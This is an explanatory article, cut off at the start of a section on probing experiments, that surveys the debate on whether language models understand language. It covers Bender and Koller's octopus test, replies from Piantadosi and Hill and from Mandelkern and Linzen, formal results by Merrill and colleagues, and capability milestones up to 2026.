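# How expert judgments about language model understanding changed as the models improved

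## What it means to ask whether a language model understands

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Since about 2020, computer scientists, linguists and philosophers have argued over whether these programs understand the language they produce. The programs improved greatly in those years, and some but not all of the experts changed their minds. It is often hard to tell what they changed their minds about, because "do language models understand?" can refer to at least three different questions, and researchers share no definition of understanding that would settle any of them.

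### How developers train a language model

The program is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all current models use the Transformer, a design from 2017 whose steps Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then adjusts every vector according to the text around it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every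 token that could come next.

Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over huge collections of text, mostly from the internet. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token that the network is trying to predict.

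Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, have people rate its answers, and adjust it towards the ones they prefer. More recently, developers have also trained models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which helps with logic and mathematics. Many of the strongest models now take in images and sound as well. A claim about systems that learned only from text therefore fits a model of 2020 much better than one of 2026.

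### What the models could do, from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a few fluent paragraphs but then tended to drift. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with the same basic design and more than a hundred times as many parameters. Given a description or a few examples, it could attempt tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Keller and Eisenmann describe as the first language model that could hold a natural conversation, and the argument about understanding spread beyond universities. GPT-4 followed in 2023. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, began to appear in late 2024. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

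In 2026 language models moved from contest problems to mathematical research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI announced in May that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, report that on 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published a protest against how AI companies were approaching mathematics, which is reproduced in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Even in that protest, the signatories grant that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. In October, OpenAI released 706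 further results together.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and every step held. Mathematicians therefore know that the proof is correct, but they do not yet understand it. Williams reports that it is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains new ideas.

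### Why success leaves the question open

People can be right without understanding why, and those who doubt that language models understand think this will always be true of the models too. One common reason for the doubt is that the training is simple. Keller and Eisenmann quote the ethicist David Leslie, who wrote in 2023 that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". If that is all they do, meaning seems to play no part in it.

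Keller and Eisenmann think this confuses the goal of training with the means by which a network reaches it. They point out that evolution rewards little more than survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Similarly, a network trained to predict text may develop elaborate internal machinery if that improves its predictions. Their reply removes one reason for saying that models cannot understand, but it doesn't show that they do, and researchers still have to find out what the machinery is.

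An older doubt applies to any machine that manipulates symbols, however it was made. *Understanding without Consciousness* summarizes its best-known form, the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives messages in Chinese, and follows a rulebook for manipulating the symbols to produce replies that look like a native speaker's. Searle held that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and concluded that symbol manipulation alone is not enough for understanding. The standard objection, called the systems reply, is that the person is only one component, and the whole system of person, rules and room does understand. Alan Turing had already compared machines with people in 1950. We judge what other people understand by how they talk and respond, without access to their inner experience, and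 Turing saw no reason to ask more of a machine.

Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi side with Turing on language models but agree with Searle about the Chinese room, because they consider his rulebook primitive. It contains fixed rules for symbols and nothing that models how meanings relate to one another. A better rulebook might change the conclusion. Searle would not have accepted this, since he argued that the quality of the rules makes no difference, and much of the later argument depends on who is right about that.

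### Four elements of understanding

In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review, Chen, Grimm and colleagues want people to state what they are claiming, and do not try to settle who is right. Any claim about understanding has the form "S understands T", and a careful speaker would specify both S and T. S could be language models as a class, one trained model such as GPT-4, or GPT-4 together with the internet or a person coaching it. T could be English syntax, word meanings, or a patient's anxiety. The review sorts uses of "understands" into two core accounts, which people may combine, and two further requirements that people may add.

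On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do certain things, such as make predictions, solve problems or say what would have happened if things had been different. This fits the way developers normally compare models, by their scores on standard tests, but it is hard to infer an ability from a score. GPT-4, for example, can score in the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers. A law graduate with a score like that usually has knowledge and general skill well beyond the questions on the exam, which is why the licensing authorities trust it. Nobody has shown that a language model with the same score has them too.

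On a model-based account, to understand something is to have internal representations whose structure matches the structure of that thing. A test score is then only evidence of understanding, and researchers have to look inside the network, with tools that are still unreliable. A system might also have the right representation without using it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

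Because of that worry, some people combine criteria. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that today's systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal models do little to unify what they cover.

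A requirement of causal history can be added to either core account. Under it, a system's representation of strawberries is about strawberries only if strawberries had some part in producing it. Defenders of language models reply that the training text came from people who had seen and eaten strawberries, so the connection exists indirectly. Critics want direct contact through senses and action, or an intention to communicate. The requirement of experience is stricter still. In an example Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not felt love, even if she knows the word. Anyone who thinks all understanding requires experience in this way will deny it to any machine without feelings, however well the machine performs. Researchers have no accepted way to measure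 experience, so evidence can do very little to confirm or refute that view.

Chen and colleagues test all of this on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances after one second, two seconds, and so on. EQUATION holds no measurements and computes the distance as d = 0.5gt², where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, that gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so the measured distances can be more accurate. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

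Two scientists can agree about every fact and every score but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects better. A scientist who thinks understanding is at least partly test performance will choose LOOK-UP, while one with a model-based account will choose EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which the table at best implies.

The ability-based answer, however, depends on which ability is tested. When asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no row for that time. If the test is handling new cases, EQUATION comes out ahead on an ability-based account too, and the two scientists may find that they disagreed about which test to use. If understanding requires a certain causal history, the answer may change again. A table of real measurements is directly tied to the falling objects that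 were measured, so LOOK-UP might count as understanding those objects, though hardly gravity. If understanding requires experience, there is no clear way to rank the two programs.

Anyone can open LOOK-UP and see that it uses a table, but it is harder to tell whether a real language model is retrieving stored answers. The model was trained on so much text that critics can nearly always suspect that it is, and defenders can rarely prove that a question was new to it.

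### Three questions under one phrase

Someone who says that language models do or do not understand may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether particular trained models understand now, and the answer can change from year to year. The second is whether a model trained only on text could ever understand, whatever its size. This question is about what is possible in principle for a kind of system, so no single model's failure can settle it. The octopus test of 2020, a thought experiment about a creature that learns language from signals alone, addresses this second question, which language researchers have also answered directly in one survey. The third question is what models will be able to do, and answers to it are forecasts that events prove right or wrong.

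An unstated premise that some task requires understanding usually connects the questions. Someone who believes that language models understand nothing, and that nobody could prove a great theorem without understanding mathematics, will predict that the models will never prove one. If a model does, that person must revise one of these beliefs. Logic alone doesn't determine which. The person can concede that the model understands, or decide that proving theorems takes less understanding than everyone had supposed.

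People easily mix up these questions. On the day of the Riemann proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a blog post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title jokingly used "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021. Many readers missed the joke and protested that systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis did not deserve the name. They inferred what the models are from what the models did. That inference works only for someone who already holds an ability-based account of understanding, or who takes such a proof as strong evidence that the models have the right internal machinery.

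Experts can change their minds about which problems language models can solve without changing their minds about whether the models understand. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) writes that "such expectations now have to be revised". This is a large change of forecast, but it does not commit him to the view that the model understands Ramsey theory, or to any view about what a system could learn from text alone. Eight days after his post, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) why AI does not "think" or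 "reason" the way humans do. She and Gowers could both be right, since he was revising his view of which problems the models can solve and she was discussing how they solve them.

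## Arguments about whether meaning can be learned from text alone

The best-known argument that a machine cannot learn what language means from text alone comes from two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It grew out of a 2018 Twitter dispute, which Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). Bender and Koller set it out in full in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Researchers and journalists had begun to describe programs such as GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model of the same period, as understanding text, which Bender and Koller thought was a mistake about what language is. They accepted that the programs were useful and improving quickly, but argued that a system trained only on the outward form of language has no way to learn meaning, however large it is and however much text it gets.

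### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form, including marks on a page, bytes in a file, and movements of the mouth or hands. People produce form for a purpose, which may be to pass on information, to get someone to do something, or just to be sociable. This purpose, the communicative intent, concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind. The intent can also concern something that isn't physical, such as a bank account or a world the speaker has made up.

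Meaning is the relation between form and intent. If E is the set of all expressions and I the set of all intents, the meaning relation M ⊆ E × I consists of pairs (e, i), where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i.

People work out a speaker's intent, i, with the help of conventional meaning, which stays the same every time an expression is used. A language such as English has its own set of pairs, C, which matches each expression e with a conventional meaning s. Bender and Koller don't specify what form s takes, and require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way to check whether a sentence is true against a model of the world. A listener gets from e to s by knowing English, and from s to i by knowing the situation and guessing at the speaker's state of mind. When a photographer asks someone to "do a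 Napoleon" for the camera, a listener who knows English can tell only that the phrase refers to the emperor. The listener still has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. They argue that such a system lacks the information needed to learn either M or C, because it receives expressions without the intents or conventional meanings that go with them. In their view, more text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

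### The octopus test

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

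Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mostly social and a reply only has to fit with what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult. But O has noticed that B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that A alone has given the reply its meaning.

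Finally, an angry bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and begs for advice on how to make a weapon. Answering well now requires an accurate mapping from words to things, which O lacks, as well as reasoning and some creativity. A would discover the deception if the bear did not eat A first. Bender and Koller also sent a similar plea to GPT-2 and judged that none of its answers would have helped.

Two further thought experiments test whether a system has learned meaning, without also testing its reasoning. In the first, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute a program. In the second, a system is trained on English text and a huge set of photographs, with nothing linking the words to the pictures, and is then asked how many dogs in a new photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller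 admit that these tests seem ridiculous and unfair. They regard the unfairness as the point, because a system that knew what Java or English means could pass the tests, and the training data contains nothing from which to learn how.

"Climbing towards NLU" also cites evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds in short sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin TV or radio. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about whether another kind of learner, with vastly more text than any child hears, must learn the same way.

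### What Bender and Koller claimed in principle, and what they predicted

The claim that training on form alone cannot teach M or C is a claim in principle, so it applies to every system of the kind defined, whatever its size or performance. The octopus story adds predictions about behaviour. O could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects and would fail to help A in the emergency. More generally, O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can connect language to the world, and a sufficiently sensitive test would reveal the difference.

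The predictions follow from the in-principle claim only with the added premise that nobody can keep giving useful answers without knowing what the words refer to. Bender and Koller defend that premise by arguing that people constantly come up with new things to talk about, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system might instead learn general patterns that let it answer new messages well, and the dispute is over whether those patterns amount to meaning.

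The octopus also learns from a narrower range of text than any real model. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that the argument implicitly compares O with models such as GPT-4. O has only the conversations of two islanders, who perhaps never mentioned bears before, while a model trained on the internet has what hunters, park rangers and novelists have written about them. The additional text is still all form, so it doesn't affect the claim in principle, but it matters a great deal to the prediction that the advice would be useless.

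Bender and Koller say their argument does not apply to a system that also learns from reading-comprehension questions, because these specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also concede that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. A learner that could recognize and interpret the tests would have what they call partial grounding, although they think a human developer would have to build that ability in.

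Other people were less careful with these limits. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes researchers who cited Bender and Koller's impossibility claim to motivate a new regularization technique, a change to how a model trains. The model still learned from form alone, so if the claim is true, the technique could not have helped it learn meaning. Readers would think that Bender and Koller had found a fault specific to the models of the day. The same paper says the argument can also be applied too broadly, because it supports no strong prediction about models with some training beyond text prediction. By that standard, the argument never supported one about ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained on people's ratings of its answers.

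### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

Michael's essay tries to clarify the claim that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, which had by then caused interest, debate and, in Michael's phrase, "sometimes outright confusion". Much of the confusion comes from the definitions. If meaning is defined as a link between language and something else, and the learner gets only language, the conclusion nearly follows even without the octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller expected this objection and replied that they had chosen the most general working definition they could, and that a definition without the link would ignore what people use language for.

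One can accept the definition and still doubt the argument, because text might carry information about the world outside it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that people use language to record their experiences, opinions and knowledge, so learning from language is already learning about the world, and a language model could in principle master language much as a person does. A group led by Christopher Potts was more cautious in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models. The group saw no guarantee that such models would ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

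In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) dispute that meaning requires a link to something outside text. They take Bender and Koller to hold that words get their meaning from reference, the connection between a word and the objects it picks out, and say that Bender and Koller assume this without showing it. Many meaningful terms pick out no object. Nobody can point to justice, perpetual motion machines cannot exist, and readers understand "aphid-sized accordion" although presumably none has ever existed.

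Words for ordinary objects, such as "stamp", also apply to things nobody considered when learning them. A country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, make them larger than a house for very large packages, or track them entirely online. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People can see that all of these would be stamps, and all of them share a role. Someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter, and then someone else delivers the letter. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. These examples illustrate conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets most of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. Most people can't explain in depth what force, mass and acceleration are, but they can still think meaningfully about f = ma, which relates the three.

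Text is then much better evidence about meaning than it first appears, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also point to a result about dynamical systems, whose state changes over time by fixed rules. A researcher can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. Text may likewise be a partial record of thought. The result doesn't prove that anyone can recover thought from text, but it is a reason not to trust intuition about what a learner could recover.

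Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and absent from others. In their view, the octopus lacks the part of "coconut" that involves how coconuts look, but has other parts. Similarly, before people knew that water was H₂O, they couldn't have identified it by its chemistry, but the word still had meaning.

Some of this criticism does not apply to Bender and Koller, who define meaning in terms of communicative intent and allow for intents about abstract or imaginary things, so "justice" is not a counterexample to their definition. The remaining disagreement is about whether a network of related concepts has to be connected to the world at some point. The meaning of "stamp" depends on "letter" and "payment", which depend on other words in turn. Following the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Bender and Koller compare a language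 model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

Even philosophers who favor conceptual role theories of meaning have reasons to doubt that text-only models meet their requirements. Ned Block's version requires the roles to connect with what a creature senses and does, and a text-only model neither senses nor does anything in the usual way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that the theory traditionally demands sensitivity to inference. Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns similarity, such as whether a model places related words close together, and a model can do that without drawing the right conclusions from either word. The theory fits logical words best, since a student can learn what "and" means by learning which inferences it allows. Yet *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which makes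 the flattest denial, holds that even a language model's "and" means nothing.

### How a word can refer when its user knows almost nothing

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Mandelkern and the linguist Linzen still treat reference as part of meaning and ask how people achieve it. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. But if a student called Luke texts the same words, he has asserted something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that outputs the sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke.

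Luke's word would refer to Peano even if Luke knew almost nothing about him. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel instead, and Luke could not tell the two men apart. The text is still about Peano, because otherwise it wouldn't be false. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, whose view is called externalism, the history of a word can settle what it refers to. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back, person by person, to Peano.

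Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call the liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call water. Their words still refer to different liquids, because people on each planet have used the word for a different liquid. Putnam also observed that many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about beeches, because they defer to people who know the difference.

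A language model might have learned Peano's name from the same false sentence as Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the model has never met Peano and may have no beliefs about him, but they point out that none of this stopped Luke from referring to him. The training text's history connects it to the world, whether or not the model has any access to that connection. Whether the model can refer to Peano therefore depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle this. They think the ordinary way chatbots converse is evidence that the model does belong, and they also discuss some reasons to think it doesn't.

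The most serious of those reasons is that a speaker must intend to refer. If this meant intending to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel. It is more plausible that the speaker need only intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as the community does. Small children meet this weaker requirement even though they can't explain reference, while ants don't meet it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models meet it. They end with the example of Izzy, who has been isolated since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to use the screen and one day writes "Get me out of here!" They presume most people would accept that Izzy had joined the community and was referring to things outside the chamber.

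Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is compatible with Bender and Koller's. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words connect to the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words are connected to it. A model's "Peano" might refer to Peano even if training taught the model nothing about what the name stands for. The model's sentences could then be true or false, unlike the ants' patterns, but this would fall well short of what most people mean by understanding.

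### A language of sums, and a proof that it can go wrong

Two mathematical papers replace the octopus thought experiment with formal definitions that allow proofs. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from the unit tests in the Java example. Programmers who write a test asserting that two expressions are equal usually expect it to pass, so code contains many true statements of equality. The paper considers the strongest form of this information, in which a learner can name any two expressions, along with their surrounding text, and be told correctly whether they have the same value there.

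The learner may make finitely many such queries about an expression and must then store a representation of it. A separate procedure then compares two stored representations and, without further queries, must determine whether the expressions are equal in any context where both can occur. If this always works, the learner has emulated the meanings. This standard is modest because the learner doesn't have to identify the expressions' values, only which expressions share one.

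In one example, the language consists of sums written with the digits 1 to 9 and a plus sign. The learner lists every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, starting with 1 to 9, then +, then 11, 12 and so on. To represent 2+6, it goes down the list asking whether 2+6 equals each string. The first match is 8, the eighth string, so it stores the number 8. The same steps give 8 for 5+3 and 4 for 2+2. The learner can then tell whether any two sums are equal by comparing their stored numbers. The search always ends because the list contains the expression itself.

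The stored number is only a position in a list. If the learner had started its list with the digit 8, it would have stored 1 for both 2+6 and 5+3, and the comparisons would have come out the same. The learner can therefore sort the sums correctly without any information that they involve quantities. Bender and Koller could fairly say that this is not yet meaning. But they had also doubted that a system could learn to execute code from code alone, and this learner gets surprisingly far with only statements of equality.

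The method depends on each expression having the same value wherever it can occur, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. For example, 2+6 equals 8 both on its own and inside 2+6+4. Variables break this property. The expression x+6 equals 8 after a program sets x = 2, but 11 after it sets x = 5, so a single stored position for x+6 cannot be right in both places.

This shows only that one method fails. To prove that every method can fail, the paper uses short Python programs, each defining a function leq() that returns whether a number n is less than a hidden number M. The learner can see n, which varies between programs, but not M, which is fixed within a language and may be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent leq() and True in a way that shows when they are equal.

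Suppose the learner queries programs in which n is 3, 10 and 500, and is told each time that leq() equals True. It would get the same answers whether M were infinite or 501, so it stores the same representations in both cases. For n = 501, however, leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 501, so the comparison must give the wrong answer in one of them. Querying larger numbers does not help, because any finite set of queries has a largest n, and M could be one more than that.

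The proof is correct but easy to overstate. A human programmer who could ask only these questions would be in the same position. The standard also requires being right in every one of infinitely many contexts, which is more than anyone asks of a person. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a learner can quickly find what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range. They acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be, if anything, harder than code.

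### Recovering entailment from the probabilities of sentences

The later paper, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022), supports the opposite conclusion. It examines whether someone who knew exactly how probable every text is could work out which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the other is true in every situation where the first is true, as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Michael, Potts and others had already suggested that writers' purposes leave traces of meaning in text, and Merrill and colleagues proved a formal version of this suggestion.

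The simplest version of the theorem assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Suppose that John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and that only two sentences exist, "at least one" and "at least two". If he has one cat, speakers can only say "at least one". If he has two, they say each sentence half the time. The probability of hearing "at least two" followed by "at least one" is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. The probability of hearing "at least two" twice is also 1/8. Under the theorem, x entails y exactly when y is as likely to follow x as x is to follow itself, so "at least two" entails "at least one".

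In the other direction, the probabilities differ. "At least one" followed by itself has a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8, while "at least one" followed by "at least two" has a probability of only 1/8, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". Someone who knew only these probabilities could work out which sentence follows from which, even without knowing what a cat is.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice described. Once such a speaker has said x, there is no information left in any y that x entails, and the only thing that affects whether they say y is the effort it takes. The same goes for saying y twice. Entailment therefore holds exactly when

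p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Each side compares saying y with stopping, after x on the left and after y itself on the right.

The formula is hard to apply because it requires the probability of someone saying the same thing twice in a row, which people rarely do. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A language model might estimate the missing probabilities instead. In a tiny artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances, a simple model's estimates separated entailments from non-entailments better than chance. Merrill and colleagues suspected that the neural models of 2022 would not do this for English, since their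 training does little to make them accurate on such unusual, repetitive texts.

The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. In the 2021 paper, a learner can ask only finitely many questions and must never be wrong, while in the 2022 paper someone already knows every probability exactly. Together they make it hard to maintain that text contains no information about meaning. If writers behave roughly as Grice described, text contains at least some information about which sentences follow from which. Bender and Koller can still reply that knowing what follows from "John has two cats" is different from knowing what a cat is.

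### The National Library of Thailand

In 2023 Bender restated the argument in a blog post, with a person in place of the octopus. The person knows neither Thai nor any related language and is in the National Library of Thailand, from which every book containing pictures or another language has been removed. They have unlimited time and all the food they need, but nobody to talk to. Bender asks whether the person could learn to understand written Thai.

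Readers tend to suggest tricks for learning Thai from text alone, such as finding a Thai translation of a novel they know well and using the story to work out the words. Bender answers that every such trick brings in something from outside the text, in this case knowledge of the novel. From the text alone, you could learn which strings are common and which tend to occur together, and you could eventually produce convincing imitations, but you still wouldn't know what any of it was about. Bender asks why we should suppose that a language model learns English this way if a person could not learn Thai this way.

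The library thought experiment is better than the octopus one in at least one respect, because the library is large and the octopus had only two correspondents. It also shows how much a human reader's prior knowledge would help. The reader already knows that people have parents, get hungry and count things, and could search the books for patterns that fit. A language model starts training with none of this knowledge. But the argument still infers what a very different learner could do with billions of adjustable numbers from what a person could imagine doing, and Piantadosi and Hill warned against that kind of intuition. They could also accept that the reader would never find out what the Thai word for "coconut" refers to, and say that a reader who had mastered its relations to every other word would have learned part of its meaning.

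### The dispute in 2026

Bender has not changed position, and repeats in lecture slides that the octopus learns only patterns in form (Bender, 2025). But the replies have become more detailed. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey them in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They think the dispute depends heavily on what people already believe about how anything comes to have a meaning, and that only some of these beliefs make a trained model's internal workings relevant.

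They also give the name "redescription fallacy" to the mistake Keller and Eisenmann pointed out, which is treating the goal of training as a full description of what the trained model does. Bender and Koller's argument is more careful, because it is about what information the training data contains. Their critics can still say that the data limits what a model could learn but doesn't show what it did learn.

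Since Mandelkern and Linzen wrote, philosophers debating whether language models can refer to things have mostly argued about intentions. Kripke's account required a speaker who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and Gary Ostertag doubts that language models can intend this. Steffen Koch replies that the models' design takes the place of this intention, because developers build them to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp would drop the requirement because people sometimes repeat a name involuntarily and still refer to what it names.

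Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to a cultural technology whose outputs inherit their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. They then raise a problem for their own view. Models seem able to make up names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with typed characters. Nobody had used those names before, so there was no meaning to inherit. They conclude that it may be reasonable to attribute intentions to the models if that best explains what the models do.

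Researchers now also disagree about whether training after the initial text prediction changes a model's grasp of meaning. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that when developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, they favour internal states that help it get facts right. Those states then acquire the function of tracking the world, roughly as the heart acquired the function of pumping blood through evolution. If this is right, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's states to the world. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that this training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its grasp of meaning unchanged, because earlier GPT models handled meaning in much the same way without it. The disagreement matters for Bender and Koller's argument because almost every model that people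 now talk to has had such training.

### What evidence could count against each argument

Bender and Koller's paper contains a good test of its main claim. A system would be trained on text and on photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then asked how many dogs are jumping in a new picture. If it reliably answered correctly, it would have connected words with things without training data that linked them, which would be strong evidence against the claim. Writing good prose would not be such evidence, because Bender and Koller hold that a reader can supply all the meaning. They also discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and that they would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.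 If someone made the same inference about every task, they would accept no result on text as a counterexample.

The prediction about the bear is easier to refute than the prediction that O's language will "eventually" diverge. If a system trained only to predict text gives A advice that would work, the octopus story is wrong about that emergency, even if it is right about meaning. The second prediction is harder to refute because no number of good replies rules out a bad one later. It is also hard to find a system trained only to predict text without any grounding. Current chatbots have had other training, and ordinary web text is full of unit tests and worked examples, some of which Bender and Koller count as partial grounding. A defender can attribute any success to that training or grounding, but then the argument applies to hardly any model in use.

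The library is a worse test because every adult goes in with a lifetime of outside knowledge. A person who came out reading Thai would seem to refute Bender, but Bender could attribute the success to that knowledge. Observation can't refute Merrill and colleagues' theorems. People can only question how well the assumptions fit real writers, who repeat themselves more than the 2022 paper's speakers do. However, researchers can test the suspicion that neural models would fail the entailment test in English by calculating the probabilities.

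Almost no factual mistake by a model would count against Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, given how little Luke knows. Their argument depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and there is no accepted test for that. Fluent conversation is evidence that it does, so the improvement in models since 2020 somewhat helps their case. Proof that models lack even the implicit intentions of a small child would count against it, if the weaker requirement about intentions is correct.

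Piantadosi and Hill's position is the most open to refutation by evidence. Their theory of what meaning is may be no easier to test than its rivals, but they also claim that language models have acquired a good part of meaning, and that the evidence lies in how a model's internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Ellie Pavlick likewise thinks thought experiments cannot settle the question without study of those states. If researchers found that the relations among a capable model's states for "stamp", "letter" and "payment" bore no resemblance to the way people relate these things, or that the model's answers did not depend on those states, Piantadosi and Hill would have to withdraw their claim about the models.

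## Experiments on what models represent

Researchers can look inside a language model much more easily than inside a person. They can record every number the network computes while it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and run the sentence again. Piantadosi and Hill, among others, expected the evidence about meaning to come from such experiments. This evidence matters most if understanding depends on internal representations, as model-based accounts hold.

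### Reading information with a probe

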